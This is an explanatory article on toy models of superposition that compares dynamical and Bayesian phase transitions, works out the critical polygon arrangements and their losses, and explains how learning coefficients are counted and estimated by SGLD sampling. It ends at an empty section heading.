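# Dynamical and Bayesian phase transitions in toy models of superposition

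## What is the toy model, and what are the two kinds of phase transition?

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that must store more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that can be present to varying degrees, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image, and the network stores it as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than two features in it, with some confusion between them. Superposition is this packing of extra features into a space. It makes a network harder to understand from its individual units, because a unit that takes part in several unrelated features has no single meaning.

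Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the model to study superposition in a network whose every weight they could inspect. They also noted in passing that features jumped from one arrangement to another during training, and that the loss dropped as they did so. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied such jumps using singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. Jumps also occur in that theory, but they occur as the amount of data grows, and the theory has no notion of training time. We need to define several terms exactly before we can ask whether the two kinds of jump are related.

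### The model

The input is a list of c numbers between 0 and 1, one per feature. The network multiplies this list, x, by a matrix W with r rows and c columns, where r is smaller than c, and so squeezes it into r numbers. It then expands these back to c numbers with the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias to each, and replaces every negative result by zero (the operation that goes by the name ReLU):

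f(x, w) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The letter w stands for all the model's parameters, which are the entries of W and the biases b. Chen and colleagues study the case with six features and two dimensions most closely. It has 18 parameters, made up of 12 entries in W and 6 biases.

Each feature i has its own column of W, written Wᵢ, which is the direction that represents the feature. Output i is the ReLU of a sum: the feature's own value times the squared length of Wᵢ, plus every other feature's value times the dot product of its column with Wᵢ, plus the bias. The terms from other features are interference. Using one matrix for both steps ("tied weights") makes clear which direction represents each feature. For r = 2, it also means that c arrows in the plane, together with the c biases, describe the network completely. Elhage and colleagues explain that the bias has two uses. It can set the output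 for a feature the network leaves out to that feature's average value, and a slightly negative bias can remove small amounts of interference from the output for a represented feature.

The model can store two features in one dimension with no error if they are never active together, and with little error on average if they rarely are. Suppose W = [1, −1] and there is no bias. If only the first feature is active, with value μ, the hidden value is μ and the outputs before the ReLU are μ and −μ. The ReLU turns −μ into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. The same holds if only the second feature is active. If both are fully active, the hidden value is 1 − 1 = 0 and the network reconstructs both as zero. This arrangement depends on the ReLU, because without it the network would reconstruct the inactive feature as −μ. In a purely linear version of the model, storing more features than dimensions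 never lowers the loss.

Sparsity, the fraction of the time that a feature is zero, thus determines how much sharing of dimensions is worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues embedded five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives essentially the same explanation, and adds that the nonlinear step that suppresses interference also shrinks the values that should come through. This happens because a negative bias subtracts from the signal as well as from the noise.

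Chen and colleagues study the limit of high sparsity, where each input has exactly one active feature. To draw an input, they pick a coordinate i uniformly from the c available and a number μ uniformly between 0 and 1, then return μeᵢ, the list with μ in place i and zeros everywhere else. All features are equally frequent and equally important. This drastic simplification is motivated by the earlier work of Elhage and colleagues, who split their loss into contributions from inputs with no active features, one, two, and so on. As sparsity approaches 100%, the contributions from inputs with two or more active features become negligible next to the contribution from inputs with one.

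In this version, the only interference is leakage from the one active feature into outputs that should be zero. When feature j is active, output i equals ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ), which is zero whenever the two columns are at least 90 degrees apart and the bias is not positive. Four features therefore fit into a plane without error if their columns form a cross, with length 1 and zero biases. Any five directions in a plane include two that are at most 72 degrees apart, so a fifth feature causes leakage unless a negative bias removes it or the network leaves a feature out. The regular polygons that appear in training are different compromises with this constraint.

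### Loss, training and critical points

The error on a single input is the squared distance ‖x − f(x, w)‖² between the input and its reconstruction. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average error over a sample of n inputs. The population loss L(w) is the average error over the whole distribution of inputs, which is what the training loss would be with unlimited data. A network with all parameters at zero outputs zero for every input, so its population loss is the average of μ², or 1/3. If a network with six features arranges four of them as the perfect cross and ignores the other two, one input in three falls on an ignored feature, and the population loss is 1/9.

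Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the data, so each step takes less computation but the path is noisier.

A critical point is a parameter at which the gradient of the population loss is zero. One example is the bottom of a valley in the loss. Another is a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Near either kind, the gradient is small, so the training steps are small and the loss curve plateaus.

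A saddle by itself is enough to produce a plateau that ends abruptly. Suppose the loss along the one downhill direction is −u²/2, where u is the distance from the saddle, and the step size is 0.01. Each step then multiplies u by 1.01, so u grows exponentially. A run that starts at u = 0.001 takes about 460 steps to reach 0.1, and the loss falls by only 0.005. The next 230 steps take u from 0.1 to 1, and the loss falls by a further 0.495. The update rule is the same throughout, and the loss is nearly flat at first because u starts so small.

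### Posterior and free energy

Bayesian learning reweights a probability distribution over parameters instead of following a path step by step. It starts with a prior, φ(w), which expresses what one assumes before seeing data. Chen and colleagues use a standard normal distribution for every parameter. After n data points, each parameter has a weight of exp(−nLₙ(w)) times its prior density. Scaling these weights so that they add up to one gives the posterior.

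The factor n in the exponent makes the posterior more sensitive to differences in loss as n grows. If two parameters have equal prior density and their losses differ by 0.01, the worse one has 37% of the better one's posterior density at n = 100 and about 0.005% at n = 1,000. Chen and colleagues include a factor of one half in front of the squared error in their probability model but omit it from the population loss. Keeping it would be equivalent to halving n, so this choice affects only the scale of n and not which critical points exist.

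Usually the question of interest concerns a whole region of parameter space and not a single parameter. The free energy of a region U is minus the logarithm of the total weight inside it:

Fₙ(U) = −log ∫_U exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Because of the minus sign, a region with low free energy has a large share of the posterior. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 3, the first has about 20 times as much posterior probability. Chen and colleagues divide parameter space into regions around the critical points and call these regions phases. The phase with the lowest free energy dominates the posterior.

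A region's free energy can be low because the loss at its best point is low, or because the region contains a very large volume of parameters that are nearly as good as that point. When n is small, a broad region of mediocre parameters can have lower free energy than a narrow region of excellent ones. As n grows, the loss counts for more, and the narrow region eventually has the lower free energy. Predicting when this happens requires a measure of how broad a region is, and the obvious measure, curvature, fails for neural networks.

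### The learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, supply the replacement, which adapts an older global quantity of Watanabe's to the neighbourhood of one parameter. Let w* be a point with the lowest population loss in its neighbourhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks like a power of ε:

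V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. (In some cases a power of log ε also multiplies the right-hand side, but this does not change λ.) When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many parameters still meet a strict tolerance.

One-parameter cases illustrate this. If the loss is w², then w² < ε holds for w between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance ε by a factor of 10,000 makes the w² interval 100 times shorter but the w⁴ interval only 10 times shorter, because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum.

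With a second parameter and the loss w₁² + w₂², the admissible region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Each of the two directions in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2. If the loss is w₁² alone and w₂ can range freely over an interval of length 1, the region is a strip of area 2ε^(1/2), and λ stays at 1/2 because the flat direction contributes nothing. Lau and colleagues also give a case in which the contributions don't simply add. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the area shrinks like ε^(1/4), because the region extends along both axes and the wider part, where w₂ is close to zero, accounts for most of the area.

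λ can be read as a measure of complexity. Lau and colleagues point out that specifying the set of good parameters takes roughly λ more bits when an already small tolerance in the loss is halved. A solution is simple in this sense if it can be described loosely without raising the loss much.

Classical statistics deals mostly with regular models. A model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and every small change in the parameters alters the distribution at a nonzero rate. Near a minimum, the loss of a regular model curves upwards in all d parameter directions. Each direction contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ = d/2. Because this value is the same at every minimum, λ cannot be used to distinguish between solutions.

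Neural networks are not regular models, because their parameters can change in some directions without changing what the network computes, and this pulls λ below d/2. Even *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* counts this way, giving a network with ten parameters and one flat valley an effective dimension of nine. The toy model has at least one such valley wherever W is not zero, because rotating all the columns of W together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, and hence WᵀW. With six features the model has 18 parameters, so at most 17 directions can raise the loss, and λ can be at most 8.5, compared with the 9 that a parameter count would give. Other flat directions depend on the arrangement of features. If a feature's column is zero and its bias is negative, its output is zero, and the bias can vary freely as long as it stays negative. Different arrangements can therefore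 have different learning coefficients within the same network, which cannot happen in a regular model.

The coefficient λ is a property of the population loss and involves no data. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) stresses that it nevertheless controls where the posterior concentrates when n is large. Since exp(−nL) is close to its peak value only where the excess loss is below roughly 1/n, the posterior at sample size n measures the volume of that region. The free energy of a phase is then nL(w*) + λ log n plus lower-order terms.

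### Two kinds of transition

A phase with a higher loss and a lower learning coefficient than another can have the larger share of the posterior at small n, but not at large n. Chen and colleagues rank the phases by posterior probability at each n and say that a Bayesian phase transition occurs at the critical sample size where two phases swap places in the ranking. These need not be the top two phases. Nothing moves from one phase to the other during the transition, because the posteriors at different sample sizes are separate distributions. For example, one could compute the posterior at n = 700 without computing the one at n = 500.

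A dynamical transition occurs when a single training run on a fixed dataset moves from near one critical point to near another without coming near a third in between. The loss typically plateaus, drops steeply, then plateaus again.

| | Bayesian phase transition | Dynamical transition |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the sample size n | training time, with the data fixed |
| What changes | a probability distribution over all parameters | the position of one parameter vector |
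| The event | two phases swap places in posterior probability | the run leaves one critical point and arrives near another |
| How one observes it | by drawing posterior samples at many values of n and counting them by phase | by following the loss and the columns of W during training |

There is some reason to expect the two kinds of transition to be connected, because the posterior concentrates around the same critical points near which SGD slows down. But Chen and colleagues state explicitly that no necessary relation holds between them. A Bayesian transition may have no dynamical counterpart, since posterior probability can shift from one phase to another however far apart they are and however high the loss between them, whereas SGD has to move between them in small steps and may never get there. SGD can also make a transition that has no Bayesian counterpart. If it moves to a critical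 point with both a lower loss and a lower learning coefficient, then, ignoring lower-order terms, the new phase has the greater posterior probability at every sample size, so the posterior never switches from the old phase to the new one.

Machine learning researchers often use "phase transition" more loosely than this, for any S-shaped loss curve, which is flat, then steep, then flat again. In an online exchange in October 2023, a commenter questioned whether such curves are phase transitions in the physicist's sense. The commenter was replying to the announcement post of Timaeus, a new AI safety organisation that works with singular learning theory. Timaeus treated the existence of phase transitions in neural network training as established, and thought the strongest criticism of its programme was that nobody yet knew how common they are. The commenter asked whether even their existence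 was established outside toy models. The commenter granted that S-shaped curves occur in larger networks, for instance when a language model forms the attention heads that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. But a phase transition in the physicist's sense involves a change in which state minimises an energy, and the commenter suspected that these curves had a simpler cause, which is that several components are useful only in combination. For example, if an output depends on the product of two weights, the slope for each weight is proportional to the other. Both weights grow slowly while they are small, then quickly, and stop once the product is right.

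Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and one of Chen's co-authors, answered by separating the two notions. A Bayesian transition is a first-order phase transition in the statistical physics sense if the posterior is treated as a Boltzmann distribution, which assigns probabilities to a physical system's states according to their energy. He knew of no agreed formal definition of a dynamical transition. He and his colleagues used the term to mean that one critical point strongly influences the training run for some time and then another does, a notion from dynamical systems theory. He conceded that the link between the two kinds was "not obvious". He and the person he was answering also agreed that the toy examples with interdependent components are dynamical transitions, which makes sense because the loss has a critical point where both weights are zero.

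An S-shaped curve can indicate a dynamical transition, though not reliably, and it leaves open whether a Bayesian transition also occurs. Murfet noted that larger systems may show no clear plateau even though critical points still shape the training run, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps.

Elhage and colleagues mostly use "phase change" in another sense, to mean a sudden change in the best arrangement of features as the sparsity or importance of a feature varies. Changing either one changes the learning problem, because sparsity is a property of the data distribution and importance is a weight on the feature's error in the loss. Chen and colleagues keep both the data distribution and the loss fixed in their comparison. Their dynamical transitions more closely resemble the earlier paper's "energy level" jumps, in which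 features switch during training from one fraction of a dimension to another.

Chen and colleagues asked whether, when SGD moves the toy model from one critical point to another, the posterior also shifts from the first to the second at some sample size. They conjectured that it does, for the transitions that occur in neural network training generally, and called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Testing it on the toy model first requires a list of the critical points.

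## Which arrangements of features are critical points of the loss?

Each input to the toy model has exactly one active feature, so the population loss can be worked out by hand. Chen and colleagues integrated it for any number of features c and any number of dimensions, and wrote the result as L = H/(3c). H, which they call the TMS potential, is a sum of error terms, scaled so that a feature whose output is always zero contributes exactly 1.

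### The terms of the loss

Output i should equal μ, the value of the active feature, when feature i is active, and zero when another feature j is active. For each output and each choice of active feature, the loss is three times the squared error averaged over μ from 0 to 1. H is the sum of these losses.

Write a for the squared length of column Wᵢ, d for the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ, and b for the bias bᵢ, and suppose first that b is zero or negative. When feature i is active, its output is ReLU(aμ + b), which stays at zero until μ reaches −b/a and then rises along a line of slope a. The cost of reconstructing the feature is

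(1 − a)² − 3(1 − a)b + 3b² + b³/a² + b³/a

Without the ReLU, the first three terms would be the whole cost. The last two correct for values of μ below the threshold, where the output is zero. A column of length 1 with zero bias has a cost of 0. If b is at or below −a, the threshold is at or above 1, so the output is always zero and the cost is 1. The cost is also 1 if the column is zero, meaning the network never represents the feature.

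When feature j is active, output i is ReLU(dμ + b), which is zero throughout unless d is positive. If d is positive and b lies between −d and 0, the output begins to rise at μ = −b/d, and the cost of the interference is

(d + b)³/d

With zero bias this equals d². A negative bias reduces it quickly because the numerator is a cube, and a bias at or below −d makes it zero.

A positive bias changes the formulas, since the output is then above zero even when nothing should be there. The cost of reconstruction keeps only its first three terms. The cost of interference is d² + 3db + 3b² if the output stays at or above zero up to μ = 1. If d is so negative that the output reaches zero sooner, the cost is −b³/d, which is a positive number because d is negative. This last case requires −Wᵢ·Wⱼ > bᵢ > 0. (The main text of the paper misprints the condition with Wᵢ·Wᵢ, which would make it impossible to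 satisfy. The proof in the appendix has it right.)

### The hexagon and the pentagon

With six features in the plane, the regular hexagon has columns of length 1.32053 and biases of −0.61814. The squared length is 1.7438, so the output for an active feature of value μ is 1.7438μ − 0.6181, or zero where that is negative. The output is therefore zero until μ passes 0.35, less than μ from there to about 0.83, and greater than μ beyond that. With these numbers, the reconstruction formula gives 0.1071.

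Each feature has two neighbours at 60 degrees, and its dot product with each is half the squared length, or 0.8719. A neighbour's output therefore starts to rise only when μ passes 0.71, and it reaches at most 0.2538. Each neighbour adds 0.2538³/0.8719, or about 0.0187, to the feature's total. The other three columns are at 120 or 180 degrees and do not interfere. The total per feature is 0.1071 + 2 × 0.0187 ≈ 0.1446. Six features give H ≈ 0.867, and dividing by 18 gives L = 0.04819.

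The pentagon's columns are shorter, at 1.17046, and its biases are weaker, at −0.28230. Its neighbouring columns are 72 degrees apart, so there is less interference to suppress. By the same calculation, each represented feature contributes only 0.0475 to H, a third as much as in the hexagon. The omitted sixth feature contributes 1, about four fifths of the total, so H = 5 × 0.0475 + 1 ≈ 1.237 and L = 0.06874.

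In a regular polygon, turning one column slightly widens one angle and narrows the next, and the two effects on the loss cancel to first order. By the same symmetry, the slope of the loss with respect to length is the same for every column, and its slope with respect to the bias is the same for every bias. A regular polygon is therefore a critical point whenever the loss per feature is stationary in the common length and the common bias. These two conditions are polynomial equations in two unknowns, which Chen and colleagues solved with Mathematica for polygons of five to eight sides.

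| Polygon | Length of columns | Bias | Cost per feature | Cost of all its features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-gon | 1.17046 | −0.28230 | 0.0475 | 0.23738 |
| 6-gon | 1.32053 | −0.61814 | 0.1446 | 0.86746 |
| 7-gon | 1.44839 | −0.96691 | 0.2498 | 1.74870 |
| 8-gon | 1.55045 | −1.29119 | 0.3466 | 2.77311 |

The last column shows how much each extra vertex adds to H: 0.24 for the fifth, 0.63 for the sixth, 0.88 for the seventh and 1.02 for the eighth. Omitting a feature adds at most 1, so with eight features the 7-gon that leaves one out has a slightly lower loss than the full 8-gon. With six features, leaving one out has no such advantage, and the hexagon has the lowest loss of the critical points that Chen and colleagues list.

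The same trade-off occurs in much larger versions of the model. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with columns of nearly equal length and one with columns close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished them. The represented group grew with the number of dimensions until it included every feature.

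### Positive biases and switched-off vertices

A polygon that leaves features out has two ways of treating each of them. If the feature's bias is negative, the output is always zero and the cost is 1. If the bias is positive, the network outputs that constant for every input, whichever feature is active. With a zero column and a bias b, the cost is 1 − 3b + 3b² when the feature itself is active and 3b² for each of the other c − 1 features, which comes to

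1 − 3b + 3cb²

This loss is smallest at b = 1/(2c), where it equals 1 − 3/(4c). The value 1/(2c) is the feature's mean, since the feature is active with probability 1/c and averages 1/2 when active. With six features, the bias is 1/12 and the loss falls from 1 to 7/8. Guo and colleagues derive a loss of the same form for an omitted feature in their larger model, where it is the feature's variance. For one active feature in six, it gives the same reduction to 7/8.

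Chen and colleagues add a plus to a polygon's name for each unrepresented feature with this positive bias. The 5⁺-gon is a pentagon whose sixth feature has a bias of 1/12, so H is 0.23738 + 0.875 and L is 0.06180. They prove that if a polygon is a critical point, giving its unrepresented features this bias always produces another critical point.

A minus marks a vertex that a large negative bias has switched off. For example, a column of length 1 with a bias of −1.2 gives μ − 1.2 before the ReLU, which is negative for every possible μ. The feature then adds 1 to the loss, as it would with no column. Chen and colleagues found such vertices only in 4-gons. In a square, the remaining vertices still reconstruct their features perfectly because they need no negative bias.

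The loss of every square in the six-feature model follows directly. Suppose φ vertices are off, and σ of the two features outside the square have a positive bias. The vertices that are still on cost nothing, those that are off cost 1 each, and the two outside features cost 2 − σ/8 between them. Therefore

L = (φ + 2 − σ/8)/18

With φ from 0 to 4 and σ from 0 to 2, this gives 15 families. The 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon bring the total to 18.

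| Arrangement | No plus | One plus | Two pluses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | | |
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 0.06180 | |
| 4-gon, all vertices on | 0.11111 | 0.10417 | 0.09722 |
| 4-gon, one minus | 0.16667 | 0.15972 | 0.15278 |
| 4-gon, two minuses | 0.22222 | 0.21528 | 0.20833 |
| 4-gon, three minuses | 0.27778 | 0.27083 | 0.26389 |
| 4-gon, four minuses | 0.33333 | 0.32639 | 0.31944 |

The 4⁺⁺⁻-gon is the square with two pluses and one minus, and its loss is 0.15278. Each minus switches off a vertex and raises the loss by 1/18, eight times as much as a plus lowers it, so the losses of the squares fall into well-separated groups of three. The 4-gon with four minuses and no plus outputs zero for every input, so its loss is 1/3, the same as that of a network whose parameters are all zero.

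### Freedom within a family

These critical points form families, partly because the bias on an omitted feature can take any negative value without changing the loss. In the pentagon, the sixth column can also be nonzero. If its bias is −0.28230 or lower, a sixth column of length up to 0.24 can point in any direction without changing the loss, because the biases suppress all the interference it would cause. Chen and colleagues found pentagons with such a "vestigial leg" when they sampled from the posterior.

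A square with one minus has still more freedom, because its three working columns only have to stay at least 90 degrees apart. They can spread out into a regular triangle without raising the loss, so the list has no separate entry for a triangle with three negative biases.

Families with both signs need a condition that the paper's definition leaves out. When an unrepresented feature has a zero column and a positive bias b, the gradient of H with respect to that column is 3b times the sum of all the other columns. A full polygon's columns add up to zero, so the gradient vanishes. If one vertex of a square is switched off and its column has shrunk, the sum is no longer zero, and moving the unrepresented column slightly in the direction opposite to the sum lowers the loss. The definition lets a switched-off column have any length below the square root of the size of its bias, but when there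 is also a plus, the point is critical only if the columns add up to zero. For a single minus, the switched-off column must therefore keep its length of 1 and have a bias below −1. This condition doesn't change the losses in the table, and every family still contains critical points.

The same gradient shows that the families with both signs consist of saddles. At a balanced point, the switched-off column can shorten slightly without changing the loss, but this unbalances the columns, and moving the unrepresented column can then lower the loss. In squares without a plus, any output that a negative bias holds strictly below zero before the ReLU stays at zero under any small change in the parameters, so it still contributes exactly 1 to the loss. The vertices that are on already contribute 0, which is the minimum possible. No nearby parameter therefore has a lower loss, and these squares are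 flat-bottomed minima. The 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon are also minima, since Chen and colleagues found that H curves upwards around them in every direction that is not flat. Gradient descent on the population loss could therefore stop permanently at many of the polygons, and this matters for which polygons training visits.

### Why the loss is not twice differentiable at a square

The formula for H changes wherever a dot product changes sign or a bias crosses one of the thresholds above. Chen and colleagues use the term "chamber" for a region where the set of acute angles is fixed. A critical point on the border between chambers requires extra care.

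The standard 4-gon lies on several borders because its adjacent columns are at exactly 90 degrees and its biases are exactly zero. With six features, suppose the bias of one vertex changes from 0 to β while everything else stays fixed. If β is negative, the only effect is a slightly worse reconstruction of that feature, and H rises by about 3β². If β is positive, that feature's output is also wrong by β when either adjacent vertex or either omitted feature is active. Each of these four cases adds 3β², so H rises by about 15β². (The opposite vertex adds only β³.)

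The slope is zero on both sides of β = 0, so the square is a critical point. But the second derivative jumps from 6 to 30, so the curvature depends on the direction from which one approaches the square, and H has no single matrix of second derivatives (Hessian) there. This rules out the simplest way of finding a learning coefficient, counting the directions in which the loss curves, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate the values for the squares numerically when c = 6.

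The pentagon in the six-feature model also lies on a border, because its sixth column is zero and could grow in a direction that belongs to any of three chambers. The biases of −0.28230 suppress any contribution from a very short sixth column, so the same formula holds throughout a small neighbourhood and H is smooth there despite the border.

### Proof, computation and conjecture

Chen and colleagues prove the closed form of the loss. They also prove that if a polygon representing all the features is a critical point, it remains one when features it does not represent are added, whether the biases of those features are negative or 1/(2c). To show that the polygons exist, they rely on numerical solutions of the two equations for c = 5 to 8. At each solution, they check that the loss curves in every direction except rotation, which leaves the loss unchanged. They make a similar check for the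 5⁺-gon with six features, but say they do not know whether such a result holds for polygons with pluses in general.

For larger polygons, their search found no solution for any c from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of 4. Plots of the two equations showed a solution for every multiple of 4 in this larger range, up to c = 204. They conjectured that for c > 8 the regular c-gon is a critical point if c is a multiple of 4, and that otherwise no such c-gon exists.

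The second half of this conjecture depends on the equations' assumption that every neighbour at an acute angle causes interference. In regular polygons with five to eight sides, each vertex has only one such neighbour on each side. In a 9-gon it has two, at 40 and 80 degrees, and a bias strong enough to limit interference from the nearer one eliminates interference from the farther one. When the equations account for this, they have a solution, and a regular 9-gon with columns of length about 1.617 and biases of about −1.542 is a critical point with a loss of 0.430 per feature. The dot product at 80 degrees is 0.454, far too small to overcome the bias.

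A short argument extends this to every k ≥ 5. Let t = −b/a be the value below which the network ignores a feature, and for each t choose the length that gives the lowest loss. At t = 0, raising t slightly lowers the loss, because it reduces interference more than it harms reconstruction. Once t reaches the cosine of the angle between neighbours, there is no interference left, and raising t further only worsens reconstruction. The loss varies smoothly between these two values of t, so it has a minimum between them, and by symmetry this minimum is a critical point of the full loss. Regular polygons with five or more sides are therefore critical points, and the negative conjecture holds only for those in which all acute neighbours interfere.

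The assumption also rules out one of the two solutions that Chen and colleagues give for c = 12. In that solution, the length is 1.24975 and the bias is −0.85483. Neighbours at 60 degrees have a dot product of 0.781, which is too small to offset the bias, so they don't interfere. The six-feature model is unaffected because its polygons can have at most six vertices.

Chen and colleagues state that their classification for c = 6 is partial. Their list of 18 leaves out some critical points that are easy to find. In one, every column is zero and every bias is 1/12, so the network outputs the mean of each feature whatever the input. All the gradients vanish there, and the loss is 6 × (7/8)/18, or about 0.292. This point is a saddle, since short columns that add up to zero lower the loss. Another is a regular triangle with columns of length 1 and three positive biases. Its loss is about 0.146,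 lower than that of any square with a minus. These gaps matter less if training and the posterior rarely come near such points, which experiments would have to test. Chen and colleagues also do not prove that the hexagon is the global minimum.

Later work has not closed these gaps, though some of it proves results about related models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also considers inputs with a single active feature, for any number of dimensions and with features of unequal frequency, but does not report a solution for the best W and b. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that features organise into tight frames if they use the full capacity of the hidden space. Tight frames are sets of vectors that cover every direction of their space equally, as the vertices of a regular polygon do. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy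 Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the lowest achievable loss, but these do not identify the critical points, and they apply to a model that has no biases and raises each output to an odd power instead of applying a ReLU.

The list is also specific to this loss and this data. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a quadratic objective can favour one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms several small shapes, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles.

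## How is the learning coefficient of each polygon found, and how reliable is it?

The closed formula gives each polygon's loss, but the learning coefficient λ depends on how the loss rises around the polygon. For the pentagon and the hexagon, λ can be found by counting directions in parameter space. For squares in the six-feature model, Chen and colleagues estimated λ by sampling, with errors that can be larger than the differences in λ between polygons.

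### Counting directions

Suppose the points near w* that share its loss form a smooth surface, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves this surface. Each of those directions contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is half their number. Chen and colleagues call such a critical point minimally singular.

At the hexagon, only rotating all the columns together leaves the loss unchanged. The other 17 of the 18 directions raise it, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the omitted feature's bias and the two coordinates of its column can also change without affecting the loss, so only 14 directions raise it and λ = 7.

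The 5⁺-gon has the same five columns as the pentagon, but because its bias is positive, changing either the bias or the sixth column now raises the loss. Changing the bias by β from its best value of 1/12 raises H, the rescaled loss, by 18β². Moving the sixth column a distance u from zero, with everything else fixed, raises H by about 1.67u². The bias and the sixth column's two coordinates were free in the pentagon, so fixing these three parameters raises λ by 3/2 to 8.5. The second derivatives that Chen and colleagues computed confirm this count.

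Going from the pentagon to the hexagon also fixes three parameters (the two coordinates of the new column and its bias), so λ again rises by 3/2. A polygon with k sides, for k from 5 to 8, has λ = (3k − 1)/2 however many features it omits, as long as the omitted features have negative biases. The 7-gon therefore has λ = 10 and the 8-gon has λ = 11.5.

### The squares

A square has no single matrix of second derivatives, so this method does not apply directly. For the model with four features, Chen and colleagues give four values, 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, depending on the region from which one approaches the square. These values match a count of the parameters that affect the loss, with each parameter adding 1/2. The four lengths and four biases affect the loss in every region, which gives 4. The three independent angles affect it only where columns at an acute angle interfere. Switching off one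 vertex lowers the values to between 3 and 4.5, and switching off three lowers them to between 1 and 2.5. For more than four features, Chen and colleagues say that they do not know the theoretical values.

However, defining λ by volume does not require second derivatives, and it gives one value for each square that is a minimum. Very close to the square, doubling every displacement quadruples the excess loss, whichever region the displacement lies in. If m independent directions raise the loss, and no combination of them leaves it unchanged, keeping the excess loss below ε allows displacements of order √ε in each direction, so the volume of points within that limit shrinks like ε^(m/2).

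With four features, changing a length or a bias worsens the reconstruction. Turning the columns relative to one another makes at least one angle acute, because the four angles add up to 360 degrees. A negative bias can suppress the resulting interference only if it is about as large as the dot product, and a bias that large itself raises the loss. Every direction except rotating all the columns together therefore raises the loss, so m = 11 and λ = 5.5, the highest value on the list.

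With six features, any nonzero column for an omitted feature lies within 45 degrees of one of the four vertices. That vertex has a bias of zero, so the omitted feature leaks into its output. Both omitted columns must stay at zero, and only their biases and the rotation are free. This leaves 15 directions and λ = 7.5. A plus fixes one more bias, so the 4⁺-gon has λ = 8 and the 4⁺⁺-gon 8.5. (The loss still rises in all the remaining directions.)

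The square thus has a higher λ than the pentagon, although it represents one feature fewer. Unlike the pentagon's negative biases, the square's zero biases don't allow a short sixth column.

Switching off vertices lowers λ quickly. With one vertex off (one minus), its length and bias can vary without changing the loss, and the two omitted columns can extend in its direction, so λ falls to 5.5. With two off, λ is 2 if the two working vertices are adjacent, because all the other columns can then move away from them, and 4.5 if they are opposite. With three off, the loss depends on only one length and one bias, and λ is 1. With four off, the loss is constant nearby and λ is 0.

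### Estimating λ by sampling

Such counts are out of reach for most networks, so Lau and colleagues devised an estimate, λ̂, that requires only the ability to compute the loss and its gradient. It comes from a random walk that starts at w* and samples parameters with weight

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term is that of the posterior, weakened by the factor β = 1/log n so that the walk ranges more widely. The second pulls the walk back towards w* with strength γ, in place of a sharp boundary around the neighbourhood. The walk itself uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step changes the parameters by

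Δw = (η/2)[−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise

Here η is the step size, and the noise is an independent normal draw for each parameter with variance η. The gradient usually comes from a small random batch of the data. The loss climbs at first, because the walk starts at the bottom of a valley, and Lau and colleagues advise discarding all steps before it levels off. The average loss over the remaining steps gives the estimate:

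λ̂ = nβ(average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*))

A one-parameter case shows why this works. If the loss is w² and the pull is negligible, the walk samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct λ. For a loss of w⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4. In general, if the volume shrinks like ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ).

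The theory behind the estimate has two gaps. A theorem of Watanabe's implies that λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased when sampling is confined to a bounded neighbourhood, but Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the pull towards w* does not confine it this way. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this softer constraint yields the same λ for suitable γ. The second gap is that the known proofs that SGLD samples correctly usually assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks (stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear step) violate this assumption. The toy model does too, since its loss grows like the fourth power of a column's length.

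The exact learning coefficients of deep linear networks are known, and Lau and colleagues compared λ̂ with them on several hundred random networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the exact values closely over the whole range. On a small ReLU network with no known λ, SGLD estimates also agreed with those from a slower sampler that corrects its numerical errors.

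But these linear networks had a loss close to zero at w*, and zero is the lowest possible loss, so there was no better solution nearby for the walk to reach. In the six-feature model, every polygon except the hexagon has a known configuration with lower loss.

### Estimates for the polygons

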